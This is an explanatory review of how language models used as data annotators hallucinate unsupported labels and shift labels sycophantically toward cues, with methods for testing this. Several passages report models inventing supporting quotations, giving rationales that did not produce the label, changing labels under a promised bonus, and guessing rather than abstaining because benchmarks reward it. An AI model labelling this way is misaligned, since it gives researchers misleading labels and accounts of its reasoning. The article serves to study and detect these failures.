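# Hallucination and sycophancy when a single language model labels data

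## What it means to let one language model label a dataset

Data annotation, or labelling, means attaching categories, scores or other structured information to raw material such as texts, so that people can count it, compare it or train software on it. A political scientist may want to know which of ten thousand speeches mention taxes, and an online platform may want to know which posts threaten someone. Until recently, people did most of this work by hand, either as trained assistants or as crowd workers, who take on small paid tasks over the internet. Large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, now do a growing share of it. They follow instructions in ordinary language and are cheap to use. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, put the price of labelling 50,000 short posts with one of the better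 low-cost models at a few dollars.

When a project relies on one model and nothing else checks the labels, all of that model's errors end up in the dataset. Two kinds of error are especially damaging when the labels require judgement. The model may hallucinate, adding content that the text does not support, or it may be sycophantic, shifting its label towards what somebody seems to want. Entries with either error look like any others in the finished dataset.

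### One labelling job from start to finish

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) works through a complete annotation job from education research. The texts are conversations in which a simple rule-based chatbot prompts university students to set a goal for the coming week. One student writes "I would like to catch up on my geography reading". After further questions, the student adds a choice between the book and a friend's notes, and a plan to count pages written per day. The researchers want to know how specific each goal is.

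That depends on a codebook, the written definitions and rules for when each label applies. Here a goal scores 0 if it is extremely broad ("Prepare for the tutorial"), 1 if the student explains some terms and leaves others vague, and 2 if nothing vague remains, as when the student names the day of the tutorial and the five articles to read for it. The model receives a prompt, a text containing its instructions, with each conversation and returns a label. The first prompt in this job described the task and named the scale from 0 to 2 but left out the scoring rules. With that prompt, the model returned a 1 for the geography student, along with a rationale, a few sentences of justification that mentioned the missing page counts and deadlines. Rationales are optional and mainly useful for finding out what went wrong.

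Checking an annotator (whoever assigns the labels, person or model) requires a gold sample, a set of items with trusted labels, usually from trained people. On ten conversations with expert scores, the model matched the experts three times and scored one point too high the other seven. In its rationale for one of the inflated scores, the model praised the goal as "specific, measurable, and actionable". The codebook covers only specificity, so the model had evidently mixed in two other qualities, probably because the prompt did not define specificity closely enough. Fang and colleagues revised the prompt, and agreement rose steeply. They advise keeping part of the gold sample out of such revisions, because a prompt tuned on a handful of items will look better on those items than on new ones.

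Labels like these become variables in social science. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched eight flagship journals from 2022 to late 2025 and found 27 papers that used language models for 50 measurement tasks, 47 of them annotation. Most often the labels went straight into the main analysis. Content moderation also uses labels, to sort posts into acceptable and abusive. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments with labels such as harassment, violence and propaganda. Developers also train models on machine-made labels, and the new models can learn the errors in them. The survey by Tan, Li and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Models for Data Annotation and Synthesis*, covers large models that label training examples for smaller ones, and models that rank or grade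 other models' answers.

The tidy codebook in the student example is not typical. In 29 of the 50 tasks that Desai and colleagues examined, the researchers named the concept with a word or short phrase, such as "offensive", but didn't define it. Only four tasks had prompts with detailed rules on what to include and exclude. Without a definition, the model applies its general notion of offensiveness instead of the researcher's. This can happen even with a full codebook. Halterman and Keith (2024) warn in *Codebook LLMs* that a model may ignore detailed definitions and rely on what it learned about the concept in training.

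### Easy labels and complex ones

Complex labelling is labelling that needs interpretation, many or open categories, several fields at once, or expert knowledge. The same sentence can be easy or complex to label, depending on the codebook. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) studies political event coding, in which an annotator turns news reports into records of who did what to whom. One report describes a human rights activist who staged a hunger strike against abuses by Algerian security forces. Almost any reader would label this as conflict rather than cooperation without consulting a codebook.

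The annotator may instead have to choose among 15 event types. A report of an activist *announcing* a hunger strike belongs under "threaten", *staging* one under "protest", and *ending* one after negotiations under "yield". All three reports contain the words "hunger strike", so the annotator can't rely on those words and has to apply a rule about whether the action lies ahead, has taken place or has stopped. Four small open models scored 0.914 on average on the two-way version of the task and 0.633 on the 15-way version, where 1 is perfect. Some political science codebooks have up to 142 categories.

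Labelling can be difficult even when there are few categories. Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, had models judge the follow-up questions that a search engine offers when a query is ambiguous. The models gave each question an overall rating, as well as marks from 1 to 5 for how well its options cover the query, how little they repeat each other and how sensibly they are ordered. Choosing among the five marks is difficult because it requires judgements on which reasonable people differ.

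### Agreement, chance and being right

Percentage agreement, the share of labels that match the gold sample, is a misleading check when one label is rare. The table shows three invented checks, each on 100 posts that are either harassment or not.

| Situation | Both "yes" | Only model "yes" | Only gold "yes" | Both "no" | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the posts are harassment | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
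| One post in ten is harassment | 4 | 4 | 6 | 86 | 90% | 83.6% | 0.39 |
| One in ten, and the model always answers "no" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

All three reach 90%, although the last model has found no harassment whatever. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In the middle row, the model labels 8 posts as harassment, and 10 are labeled harassment in the gold sample. If both sets of labels were assigned at random at these rates, they would agree on "yes" with probability 0.08 × 0.10 and on "no" with probability 0.92 × 0.90, for a total of 0.836. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or 0.39. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha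 also corrects for chance, and it can handle more than two annotators, missing labels and ordered scales. For the ten student conversations, alpha was 0.222 with the first prompt, and Fang and colleagues eventually raised it to 0.894.

Real data show the same gap between the two kinds of measure. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), all three doctoral students, independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. In four of the studies, where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, they agreed more than 85% of the time, but alpha stayed below 0.45. These low alphas should also be read with care, because with 100 texts and a rare label, changing a single answer can move alpha a good deal. Percentage agreement is still among the most common measures in the journals that Desai and colleagues surveyed.

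Even a high kappa shows only that two sets of labels match. Haman built a test of 1,000 artificial posts about academic research, in categories such as praise, criticism and sarcasm, and the best cheap models agreed with the reference labels 97 to 99% of the time. The reference labels came from three more powerful models. Haman kept a post only if all three gave it the same label, then checked the results by hand. The score therefore measures how closely cheap models follow more powerful ones on clear cases. If the three had misread a post in the same way and the manual check had missed it, a cheap model that read the post correctly would have been marked wrong. When several models give an item the same wrong label, they make a shared error, which measuring agreement among those models cannot reveal.

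Disagreement between a model and human coders is also ambiguous, because human gold labels contain mistakes and sometimes the codebook itself is at fault. For one of their 14 tasks, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and agreement among the three human coders (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on the same texts. Before that revision, a model's disagreement with one of the coders would have been weak evidence that the model was wrong.

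### Hallucinated labels

For most labelling, a label is right if the text justifies it under the codebook, regardless of whether it matches the gold sample or is true in the world. This standard is called text support. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) gives the example of a text that names a famous actor but doesn't mention the person's work, and a codebook with a field for the occupation that the text states or implies. The label "actor" is true of the person but wrong under the codebook, because the correct entry is "cannot determine". Giving that answer in place of a substantive label is called abstention.

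Text support and truth can combine in four ways. In the examples below, adapted in part from Wang and Song, X stands for the actor's name.

| | True of the famous actor | Not true of the famous actor |
|---|---|---|
| **The text supports the label** | "X stars in a new film this spring." Label: *actor*. Valid. | "X is a 58-year-old plumber living in Winnipeg." Label: *plumber*. Valid; X may be a namesake, or the text may be mistaken. |
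| **The text does not support the label** | "X recently joined a community choir." Label: *actor*. Invalid, though true. | "X recently joined a community choir." Label: *teacher*. Invalid and false. |

A hallucinated label is one in the bottom row, or more generally any label, quotation or rationale whose content the text does not support. This definition is wider than the everyday use of "hallucination" for false statements because it includes labels that are true but unsupported. These labels are memory shortcuts, in which the model fills in from its training what the text leaves out. An encyclopaedia would confirm such a label, and a human coder who recognises a name in the text may make the same mistake. In Wang and Song's experiment with the names of public figures, 98.6% of one model's unsupported labels were true of the famous namesake. Such labels still distort the comparison they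 were meant for, because only people with recognisable names receive the extra information, and a variable that should describe texts partly records fame.

### Sycophantic labels

A label is sycophantic if it shifts towards what a cue suggests is wanted, although the cue is no evidence about the item. A cue is anything in the prompt or conversation that hints at a wanted answer, such as a suggested label, an earlier score or the researcher's hypothesis. This definition adapts a rule from *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026), which calls a reply sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift compromises accuracy, independence or proper correction. For labels, the third condition depends on whether the cue carries evidence. For example, the model has a reason to change a label when a colleague points to a sentence it overlooked,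 but not when the colleague only expresses doubt.

*SyPS* (2026) tests how prompts affect sycophancy. In one clear example, someone asks whether it was wrong to want payment for emotional labour, and the model has to rule for or against them. It ruled against the person when the framing was neutral, but in their favour when the framing sought validation, although the underlying question was the same.

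A sycophantic label can also be correct. If a cue changes a label from wrong to right, the label is still sycophantic, because a cue in the other direction might have changed it back.

Removing the cue and running the item again helps tell the two failures apart. A sycophantic label changes when the cue is removed, while a hallucinated label can appear even under a neutral prompt. Models can also give different answers to an identical prompt, so one changed label is weak evidence of sycophancy until the same prompt has been run several times to measure how much the answers vary.

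Some labels are both hallucinated and sycophantic. Wang and Song added a sentence to their instructions that promised the model a bonus for each specific category it gave instead of "cannot determine". On texts with no information about the person, this raised the rate of memory shortcuts by 12.4 percentage points. For example, when the model labels a choir singer "actor" with the bonus sentence and "cannot determine" without it, "actor" is hallucinated because the text doesn't support it, and sycophantic because the model gives it only with the cue.

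Some errors, such as preferring whichever option comes first in the list or misreading a rule, are neither hallucination nor sycophancy. He et al. reversed the order of the codebook entries without altering the definitions, and 21.2% of the labels changed.

### Where models match human annotators

Surveys of the field from 2024 describe models that are now several generations old. *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators* (Pavlovic and Poesio, 2024) compared twelve studies, most of them about OpenAI's GPT models and English text. The studies that compared GPT models with the majority vote of human annotators were broadly favourable. Some found that the models produced better labels than crowd workers, in one case at about a thirtieth of the cost. Results were weaker for implicit hate speech, empathy and dialect, and small changes in the prompt's wording could alter the labels. Two studies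 examined whether models reproduce the spread of human opinion on subjective questions, and neither found them ready to do so. Another 2024 survey, by Tan and colleagues, also listed hallucination as a limitation and recommended checking annotations both automatically and manually.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers. Many of them recommended automatic labelling without rigorous validation, and only eight argued against it. In the journals that Desai and colleagues studied, authors reported no validation for eight of the 50 tasks.

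Later studies differ from earlier ones on which tasks models do well and badly. In Tavakoli and Zamani's search task, four models from around 2024, including GPT-4o, still fell short of human annotators on subjective and fine-grained ratings. Haman's results show how quickly findings about older models can go out of date. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind many early studies, reached 79.6% on the balanced half of the test, well below the best cheap models of 2025. Sarcasm was still the weakest category overall. On average, the 59 models correctly identified 52% of sarcastic posts, compared with 93% or more for every other category, and one small model that can run on an ordinary computer caught 4% of the hardest cases.

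The strongest evidence in the models' favour comes from Nakamura and colleagues, who applied the same codebooks as 13 models and 165 crowd workers. On the seven tasks where the human coders agreed relatively well, with an average alpha of 0.61, every model but the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the seven harder tasks, human agreement dropped to 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowd workers did worse than the models throughout. Models and humans also had trouble with the same texts, which suggests that vague texts and vague rules cause much of the difficulty. But these were all yes-or-no tasks. The three coders had also neither trained on them nor discussed difficult cases, so a practised team would be harder for the models to match.

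Results are more mixed outside such tasks. On Bangla hate speech, Hasan and colleagues found scores below 0.45 out of 1 for some well-known models, and labels that changed with the wording of the prompt, though the models they tested were old by 2026. Haman's literature review includes a study of ethnographic texts in which models were far from reliable even on features that human coders agreed about. Most of these evaluations compare a model's labels with someone else's. They seldom record whether the text supports a label or whether a hint in the prompt would change it, so a model can score well and still produce a fair number of hallucinated or sycophantic labels.

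## How hallucinated content gets into a label

Most of what researchers know about how models add unsupported content comes from tasks other than labelling. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) classifies these errors and traces their causes.

### Factuality and faithfulness

Earlier research on machine-written text divided hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source text, and extrinsic ones, which add something that cannot be confirmed from the source. Huang and colleagues instead distinguish factuality (agreement with the real world) from faithfulness (agreement with the user's instructions, the supplied text and the answer's own reasoning).

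A factuality hallucination may contradict a known fact, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. It may also be a fabrication that nobody can verify, as in the survey's example of a model claiming that the construction of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed.

A model's answer can be unfaithful in three ways. In an instruction inconsistency, the model does something other than what the user asked, such as answering the question "What is the capital of France?" when told to translate it into Spanish. In a context inconsistency, the answer departs from the supplied text, for example by placing the source of the Nile in a mountain range when the text places it in the Great Lakes region. In a logical inconsistency, the answer contradicts itself, as when a model correctly reaches 2*x* = 8 and then concludes that *x* = 3.

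Labels should follow a text and a codebook, so faithfulness matters more here than factuality. But a memory shortcut, such as labeling the famous choir singer "actor", is hard to classify because it is neither a factual error nor a contradiction of the text. Whether it counts as "extrinsic" depends on the definition. Huang and colleagues first apply the word to content that the source can't verify, and a few pages later to content that neither the source nor outside knowledge can verify. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, keeps both pairs of terms but defines extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with the training data or reality, which would exclude "actor". It is simpler to judge a label by whether the text supports it.

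A more recent revision covers agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps and use tools such as web search. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derived five categories of agent hallucination (planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction and tool use) from 140 records of agents at work. In one subtype, the agent misrepresents a source while summarising it, and later steps build on the faulty summary. Labelling could go wrong in the same way if a model summarises a long interview and then labels the summary. If the summary adds a motive that the speaker never gave, the label can be faithful to the summary but unsupported by the interview. Such errors are hard to trace. The best of 13 models tested found the step that caused an error 41.1% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately kept only records on which models disagreed.

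These surveys draw mostly on question answering and summarising. The examples in Huang and colleagues are nearly all questions or summaries, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) lists question answering, summarisation and code generation as the tasks in which earlier studies found hallucinations. A model that labels data has a source to follow, as in summarising, but its output is usually a word or number from a fixed list. Until someone tests labels directly, we can only infer whether the same errors occur in them and how often.

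### Causes in data, training, generation and the prompt

Some causes of hallucination lie in the training data. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model summarized a news item about a Dr. Kim who had published a paper on quantum computing. The summary said "Dr. Kim from South Korea", although the item gave no country. The model had no information about this Dr. Kim's nationality, only an association between the surname and a country. A model annotator filling in a "country" field could make the same mistake, and more often for some ethnic groups than for others. Training data also cover specialist subjects thinly, and they stop at a certain date, so a model that fills in a politician's office from memory may enter one that the person has since left.

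After learning to predict text, a model is usually fine-tuned, which means it is trained further on example instructions with good answers. Fine-tuning can make hallucination more likely. If every example has a full answer, the model isn't trained to decline. Examples with facts the model hasn't already learned also seem to encourage hallucination, since they train it to give answers that its earlier training doesn't support. Later training on human ratings can make the model agree with users even when they are wrong.

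Other causes arise while the model writes its answer. Models generally choose each word with some randomness, and more randomness raises the risk of an unsupported word. Models can also give too much weight to the words they have just written and too little to the source, especially in long answers. This could matter when a model writes a rationale before its label, because the label is then based partly on any unsupported phrase early in the rationale. The studies behind this list used models several generations old, so the list is more useful as a guide to what to check than as a measure of how much each cause matters today.

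Cossio adds the prompt as a cause, and another 2025 survey, *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, separates errors due to prompting from errors due to the model. This distinction is useful to anyone running a labelling job because the prompt is the part they control. If a codebook requires an occupation and has no "cannot determine" option, any model that follows instructions will produce unsupported labels.

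### Four forms of hallucinated label

The table translates the surveys' categories into labelling. The examples are invented.

| Form | Text and task | Model's output | Nearest type in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a silent text from memory | "We flew Ryanair to the wedding." Enter the airline's home country if the text gives it. | *Ireland* | Context inconsistency |
| Quoting evidence that is not in the text | "The council put off the vote on the shelter." Label the council's stance and quote the evidence. | *Opposed*: "The council spoke out against the shelter." | Context inconsistency |
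| Inventing a category | "Activists sat down on the motorway." Choose *threaten*, *protest* or *yield*. | *Civil disobedience* | Instruction inconsistency |
| Writing a rationale that did not produce the label | "The union attacked the minister's plan." Choose *protest* or *disapprove*. | *Protest*, "because the union shows public dissent". With the list reversed: *disapprove*, "because the union voices criticism". | None that fits well |

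A model is most likely to add remembered facts when the text lacks the information it needs. Wang and Song found that three commercial models always followed the text when it contradicted what they had memorized about a famous person, but one of them often filled in remembered facts when the text gave no information. A check that only uses texts with clear evidence would miss this error.

An invented quotation does more harm than an unsupported label alone because it looks like proof. The model generates a quotation word by word, like any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees an exact copy. It may merge two sentences or replace a neutral phrase with a stronger one that suits the label. In the example, the quotation turns a postponement into opposition, and a reviewer who reads only the quotation would approve the label.

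Invented categories are easy to detect because a program can compare each label with the list. But if the software converts an invented label such as "civil disobedience" to the nearest permitted one, that conversion is a coding decision that the codebook doesn't contain. Many systems can instead restrict the model to the listed options. This prevents invented categories, but unless the list includes "other" or "cannot determine", a text that fits none of the options still gets one of them, and a comparison with the list can no longer detect the error.

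The rationale in the last row is different because the text supports both versions of it. Each version still falsely implies that the model chose the label for the reason given, when the label depended on the order of the list. The survey's "logical inconsistency" covers only a rationale that contradicts its label, such as one that lists three vague terms in a student's goal when the label is the top score for specificity. A rationale that agrees with its label may still have been written to fit it. Such a rationale can help a reviewer find a misread rule, but it is weak evidence that the label is right.

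### Why models guess instead of abstaining

In several of these cases the model could have abstained. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why models often don't. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues begin with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Even flawless training text would contain facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. They prove that producing valid answers is in a sense harder than recognising them. The model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge answers in an even mix of valid and invalid ones. For patternless facts under idealised conditions, they derive a simpler bound. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear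 exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage, because the number of facts that appear only once indicates how many others the data leave out.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose among models and training methods, so guessing tends to persist. Human raters also often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so a plausible invention can earn more reward in training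 than an admission of ignorance.

The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's confidence *c* is the probability that its answer is correct, the expected score for answering is

$$c \cdot 1 - (1-c)\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

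Answering pays when this is greater than 0, the score for abstaining. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *c*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *c*)*t*. The term −*ct* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$c > t$$

The model should therefore answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 0 at *t* = 0, 1 at *t* = 0.5, 3 at *t* = 0.75 and 9 at *t* = 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.)

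Suppose a prompt asks for the occupation that a text states or implies, and the text reads "On my feet all night again, and the ward was full." The model gives "nurse" a 60% chance of being the correct label, because the writer could also be a doctor or a porter.

| Confidence in "nurse" | Expected score at *t* = 0 (no penalty) | Expected score at *t* = 0.75 (penalty 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60: answer | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60: abstain |
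| 0.75 | 0.75: answer | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0: no difference |
| 0.90 | 0.90: answer | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60: answer |

With *t* = 0, the model should answer even when its confidence is only 5%. If a dataset has a hundred texts like the one about the ward, and the model's 60% confidence is accurate, this policy produces about 60 correct labels and 40 wrong ones that look the same. With *t* = 0.75, the model marks all hundred "cannot determine". That may be too cautious for a first sorting before human review but appropriate for labels that go straight into an analysis.

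Labelling complicates the rule in two ways. First, "cannot determine" can be the correct label, whereas "I don't know" is never the correct answer in a quiz. If the gold sample includes texts that don't settle the label and counts abstention on them as correct, abstaining earns a full point even without a penalty for wrong answers. Second, the model's confidence may be about the person described instead of the text. A model may assign 99% confidence to the label "actor" for a famous choir singer, which clears any reasonable threshold. The threshold guards against labelling from memory only if the prompt asks how likely it is that the *text* supports the label.

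### Whether a stated penalty works

Writing a penalty for wrong answers into a labelling prompt can help only if the model adjusts its answers to the penalty, because the prompt doesn't retrain the model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on 4,326 short factual questions with four leading models of late 2025. At a penalty of 1, where the score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. The other three models improved by 0.03 to 0.20. All four abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but still too rarely. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

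The same experiment shows how ordinary scoring discourages caution. When GPT-5 had to abstain whenever two of its answers disagreed, it made fewer errors. But its accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

The wording of an instruction to abstain can matter as much as the confidence threshold it sets. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested a prompt that told models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold. The prompt worked for several models, but Gemma 3 27B, a small open model from Google, abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time when the threshold was 100%. A project that relies on such an instruction should first test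 it on texts where the model ought to abstain.

The main objection to explaining hallucination by incentives is that not every wrong answer is a guess. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can repeat common human misconceptions, and that a confident answer need not be correct. Penalties don't prevent a wrong answer that the model is 95% sure of. In labelling, a model that reads "protest" in its everyday sense instead of the codebook's may misapply the rule with complete confidence.

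Kalai and colleagues trace many errors to the first stage of training, false statements in the data and models poorly suited to a task, not just to grading. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The incentive argument has a narrower purpose, to explain why guessing persists when later training could reduce it, and it does that well. Stated penalties also expose overconfidence, as the negative scores did. But the objection still applies to labelling prompts, because a penalty can reduce guessing without reducing confident misreadings.

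### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how models behave when they don't know a fact. Its current version has 3,000 open-answer questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

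This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not answer correctly. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort, the setting at which it reasons most before answering. Yet only one other model answered more of the questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), so the ability to answer correctly is evidently separate from the ability to abstain on the remaining questions.

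The 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions Astra didn't answer correctly, so most of its answers could still have been right. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 16. Its hallucination rate is 24/40, or 60%, but it gave a wrong answer to only 24% of the questions. The measure counts confident mistakes as well as wrong guesses, and leaves out guesses that happened to be right.

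Rates also depend heavily on the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for the earlier GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. Even on AA-Omniscience, older rates aren't directly comparable with current ones, because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy and revised others in October. In the firm's overall ranking of models, the hallucination rate has a weight of 5% and accuracy on the same test has a weight of 10%. This gives developers some of the incentive to abstain that Kalai and colleagues called for.

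None of these figures is an error rate for labels. In AA-Omniscience, the model answers questions from memory, without a source text, whereas an annotator has the text and should often set its memory aside. A model that guesses freely about obscure facts may still read a clear text without error, and one with a low rate on the test may misapply a codebook or abstain where the text supports a label. A correctly remembered fact also earns credit on AA-Omniscience, but using it in place of the text would produce a hallucinated label in an annotation job.

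## Testing whether a label rests on the text

A project has to measure on its own task how often a model's labels include content the text does not support. Specially written test items work better for this than an ordinary gold sample. Texts drawn at random rarely combine a recognisable name with missing information, so the gold sample may contain no item where the model could fill the gap from memory.

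### Writing items with a known answer

The tester picks one field from the codebook, such as occupation, and writes several short texts about the same person. Each text contains different evidence, and its wording determines the correct label. The texts below follow Wang and Song's design, with simplified wording and labels. X stands for a famous actor's name.

| Version | Text | Correct label | Error it can reveal |
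|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | "X acts in films." | *actor* | Abstaining despite clear evidence |
| Explicit conflict | "X is a plumber." | *plumber* | Putting memory above the text |
| Implicit conflict | "X repairs pipes and boilers for local families." | *plumber* | Missing a clue, or putting memory above it |
| Silent | "X enjoys baking bread." | *cannot determine* | Filling a gap from memory |

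Each text that doesn't state the person's occupation needs a second version with an invented name. If the model enters "actor" for X but abstains for the invented name, the label probably came from training data about X. If it enters "baker" for both, it has inferred too much from the text's mention of bread.

A handful of silent texts is not enough. If a model fills in an unsupported label on a share *r* of such texts, the chance that *n* of them reveal no case at all is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the tester needs

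$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing the model make up at least one label, a tester needs 17 texts that don't contain the answer if the model makes up a label for 17% of such texts, 59 if it does so for 5%, and 299 for 1%. With only 20 such texts and a 2% rate, the tester would see no made-up labels about two times out of three.

The list of labels needs a "cannot determine" option, and the prompt should explain when to use it. Wang and Song instructed the models to use only what the text states or clearly implies, and otherwise to choose "cannot determine". This option should be separate from "no", "other" and "neutral", which are claims about the text. For example, answering "no" to "Does the writer have children?" means that the writer is childless.

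### Checking quotations

Test items cover only texts the tester wrote. For the real texts, researchers can ask the model to copy the words that justify each label, and can then check the copied words in two steps.

A program first searches the text for the quotation. It should ignore differences in spacing, line breaks and the style of quotation marks, but it shouldn't accept a changed word, because the model may have invented that word. If the model joins two passages with an ellipsis, the program has to find each passage separately. When the search fails, the model has altered or made up its evidence. The label may still be right, but a person should check it.

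Searching the text for a quotation can confirm that the words appear there, but not that they support the label. Wang and Song gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna the text "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden". The model labelled the singer's occupation as entertainment, explaining that "Sheryl Crow is identified as an entertainer". The table shows how the two checks would treat three quotations a model might offer for this label.

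| Quotation offered | Is it in the text? | Does it support "entertainment"? |
|---|---|---|
| "Sheryl Crow is identified as an entertainer" | No | The search has already failed |
| "Sheryl Crow" | Yes | No, a name is not an occupation |
| "keeps a small vegetable garden" | Yes | No |

In the second step, a reviewer reads the quotation beside the codebook entry and asks whether someone who had never heard the name would assign the label. The reviewer also needs to see the surrounding sentence. In "The minister denied that she supports the ban", the words "she supports the ban" pass the search but reverse the meaning. This step takes judgement, so on a large dataset a person can do it only for a sample.

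Some labels have no quotable evidence because they rest on the whole text. "Contains no threat" is one, and a label for sarcasm may be another. Other concepts have several parts, and a single quotation covers only one of them. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) proposes splitting such a concept into components, asking for a quotation for each, and combining the answers by a written rule. Its example is "care", one of the basic moral concerns in a theory from psychology. A text expresses care if it presents a suffering being, treats the suffering as morally relevant and takes a stance on it, and if the concern is distinct from neighbouring ones such as fairness or loyalty. "The shelter left its dogs without water for three days, which is a disgrace" meets these conditions. "Dogs can survive about three days without water" uses much of the same vocabulary but does not express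 care, because it doesn't condemn anything.

Pita argues that agreement with human coders can't distinguish a model that applies the theory from one that reacts to words that often accompany the concept. If a program uses a written rule to compute the final label from the model's component answers, anyone can see which component decided the label. But the model may still reach those answers by reacting to associated words, and then find a quotation that fits.

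Splitting a question can also change the results. Pita cites studies in which GPT-4 labeled online comments for moral concerns. With a separate yes-or-no question for each concern, it found only about 15% of the comments that human coders had marked as about authority. With all the concerns in one prompt, it used the authority label far too often, and only 13 to 19% of those labels were correct. A prompt that splits a question into components therefore needs its own check against a gold sample.

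### An audit with famous names

In late October 2026, Wang and Song ran a large version of the silent-text test on GPT-5.6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. They took the previous year's 1,000 most-viewed English Wikipedia articles about people and removed five that weren't about individuals, leaving 995 public figures. They got each person's occupation, country, age bracket and gender from Wikidata, a public database.

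Each famous name had up to four control names. One shared the first name, one shared the surname, one differed from the full name by a single small edit, and one was an unrelated synthetic name matched for region and gender. All names in a group appeared in otherwise identical texts, so a difference between the labels for a famous name and its synthetic control suggests that the model used information about that person from outside the text. Across all parts of the study, each model received 121,594 different prompts.

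Wang and Song first asked the models whether they knew the names. The models recognised 93 to 99% of the public figures, so they could have relied on prior knowledge instead of the text. They also identified 5 to 20% of the synthetic names as known, which shows why the controls were necessary.

No model gave a remembered answer that contradicted the text, even where the text only implied the right answer. Claude got about 6% of the implied occupations wrong, but none of those errors matched the famous person's real occupation.

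When the text did not state the field being labeled, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the remembered occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for famous names than for synthetic ones. The gap was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country. Claude and Gemini always abstained on all three fields. For Luna, sharing only a first name or surname with a celebrity had no effect, and changing a celebrity's name by one edit led to a remembered label about 1% of the time. Luna's occupation gap was 30.7 points for people who had drawn attention all year and 7.3 for those who had drawn it for a single month.

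Luna gave 359 unsupported labels for occupation, age and country under the standard prompt. A fact check against Wikidata would have caught only five of them, because the other 354 (98.6%) were true of the famous person.

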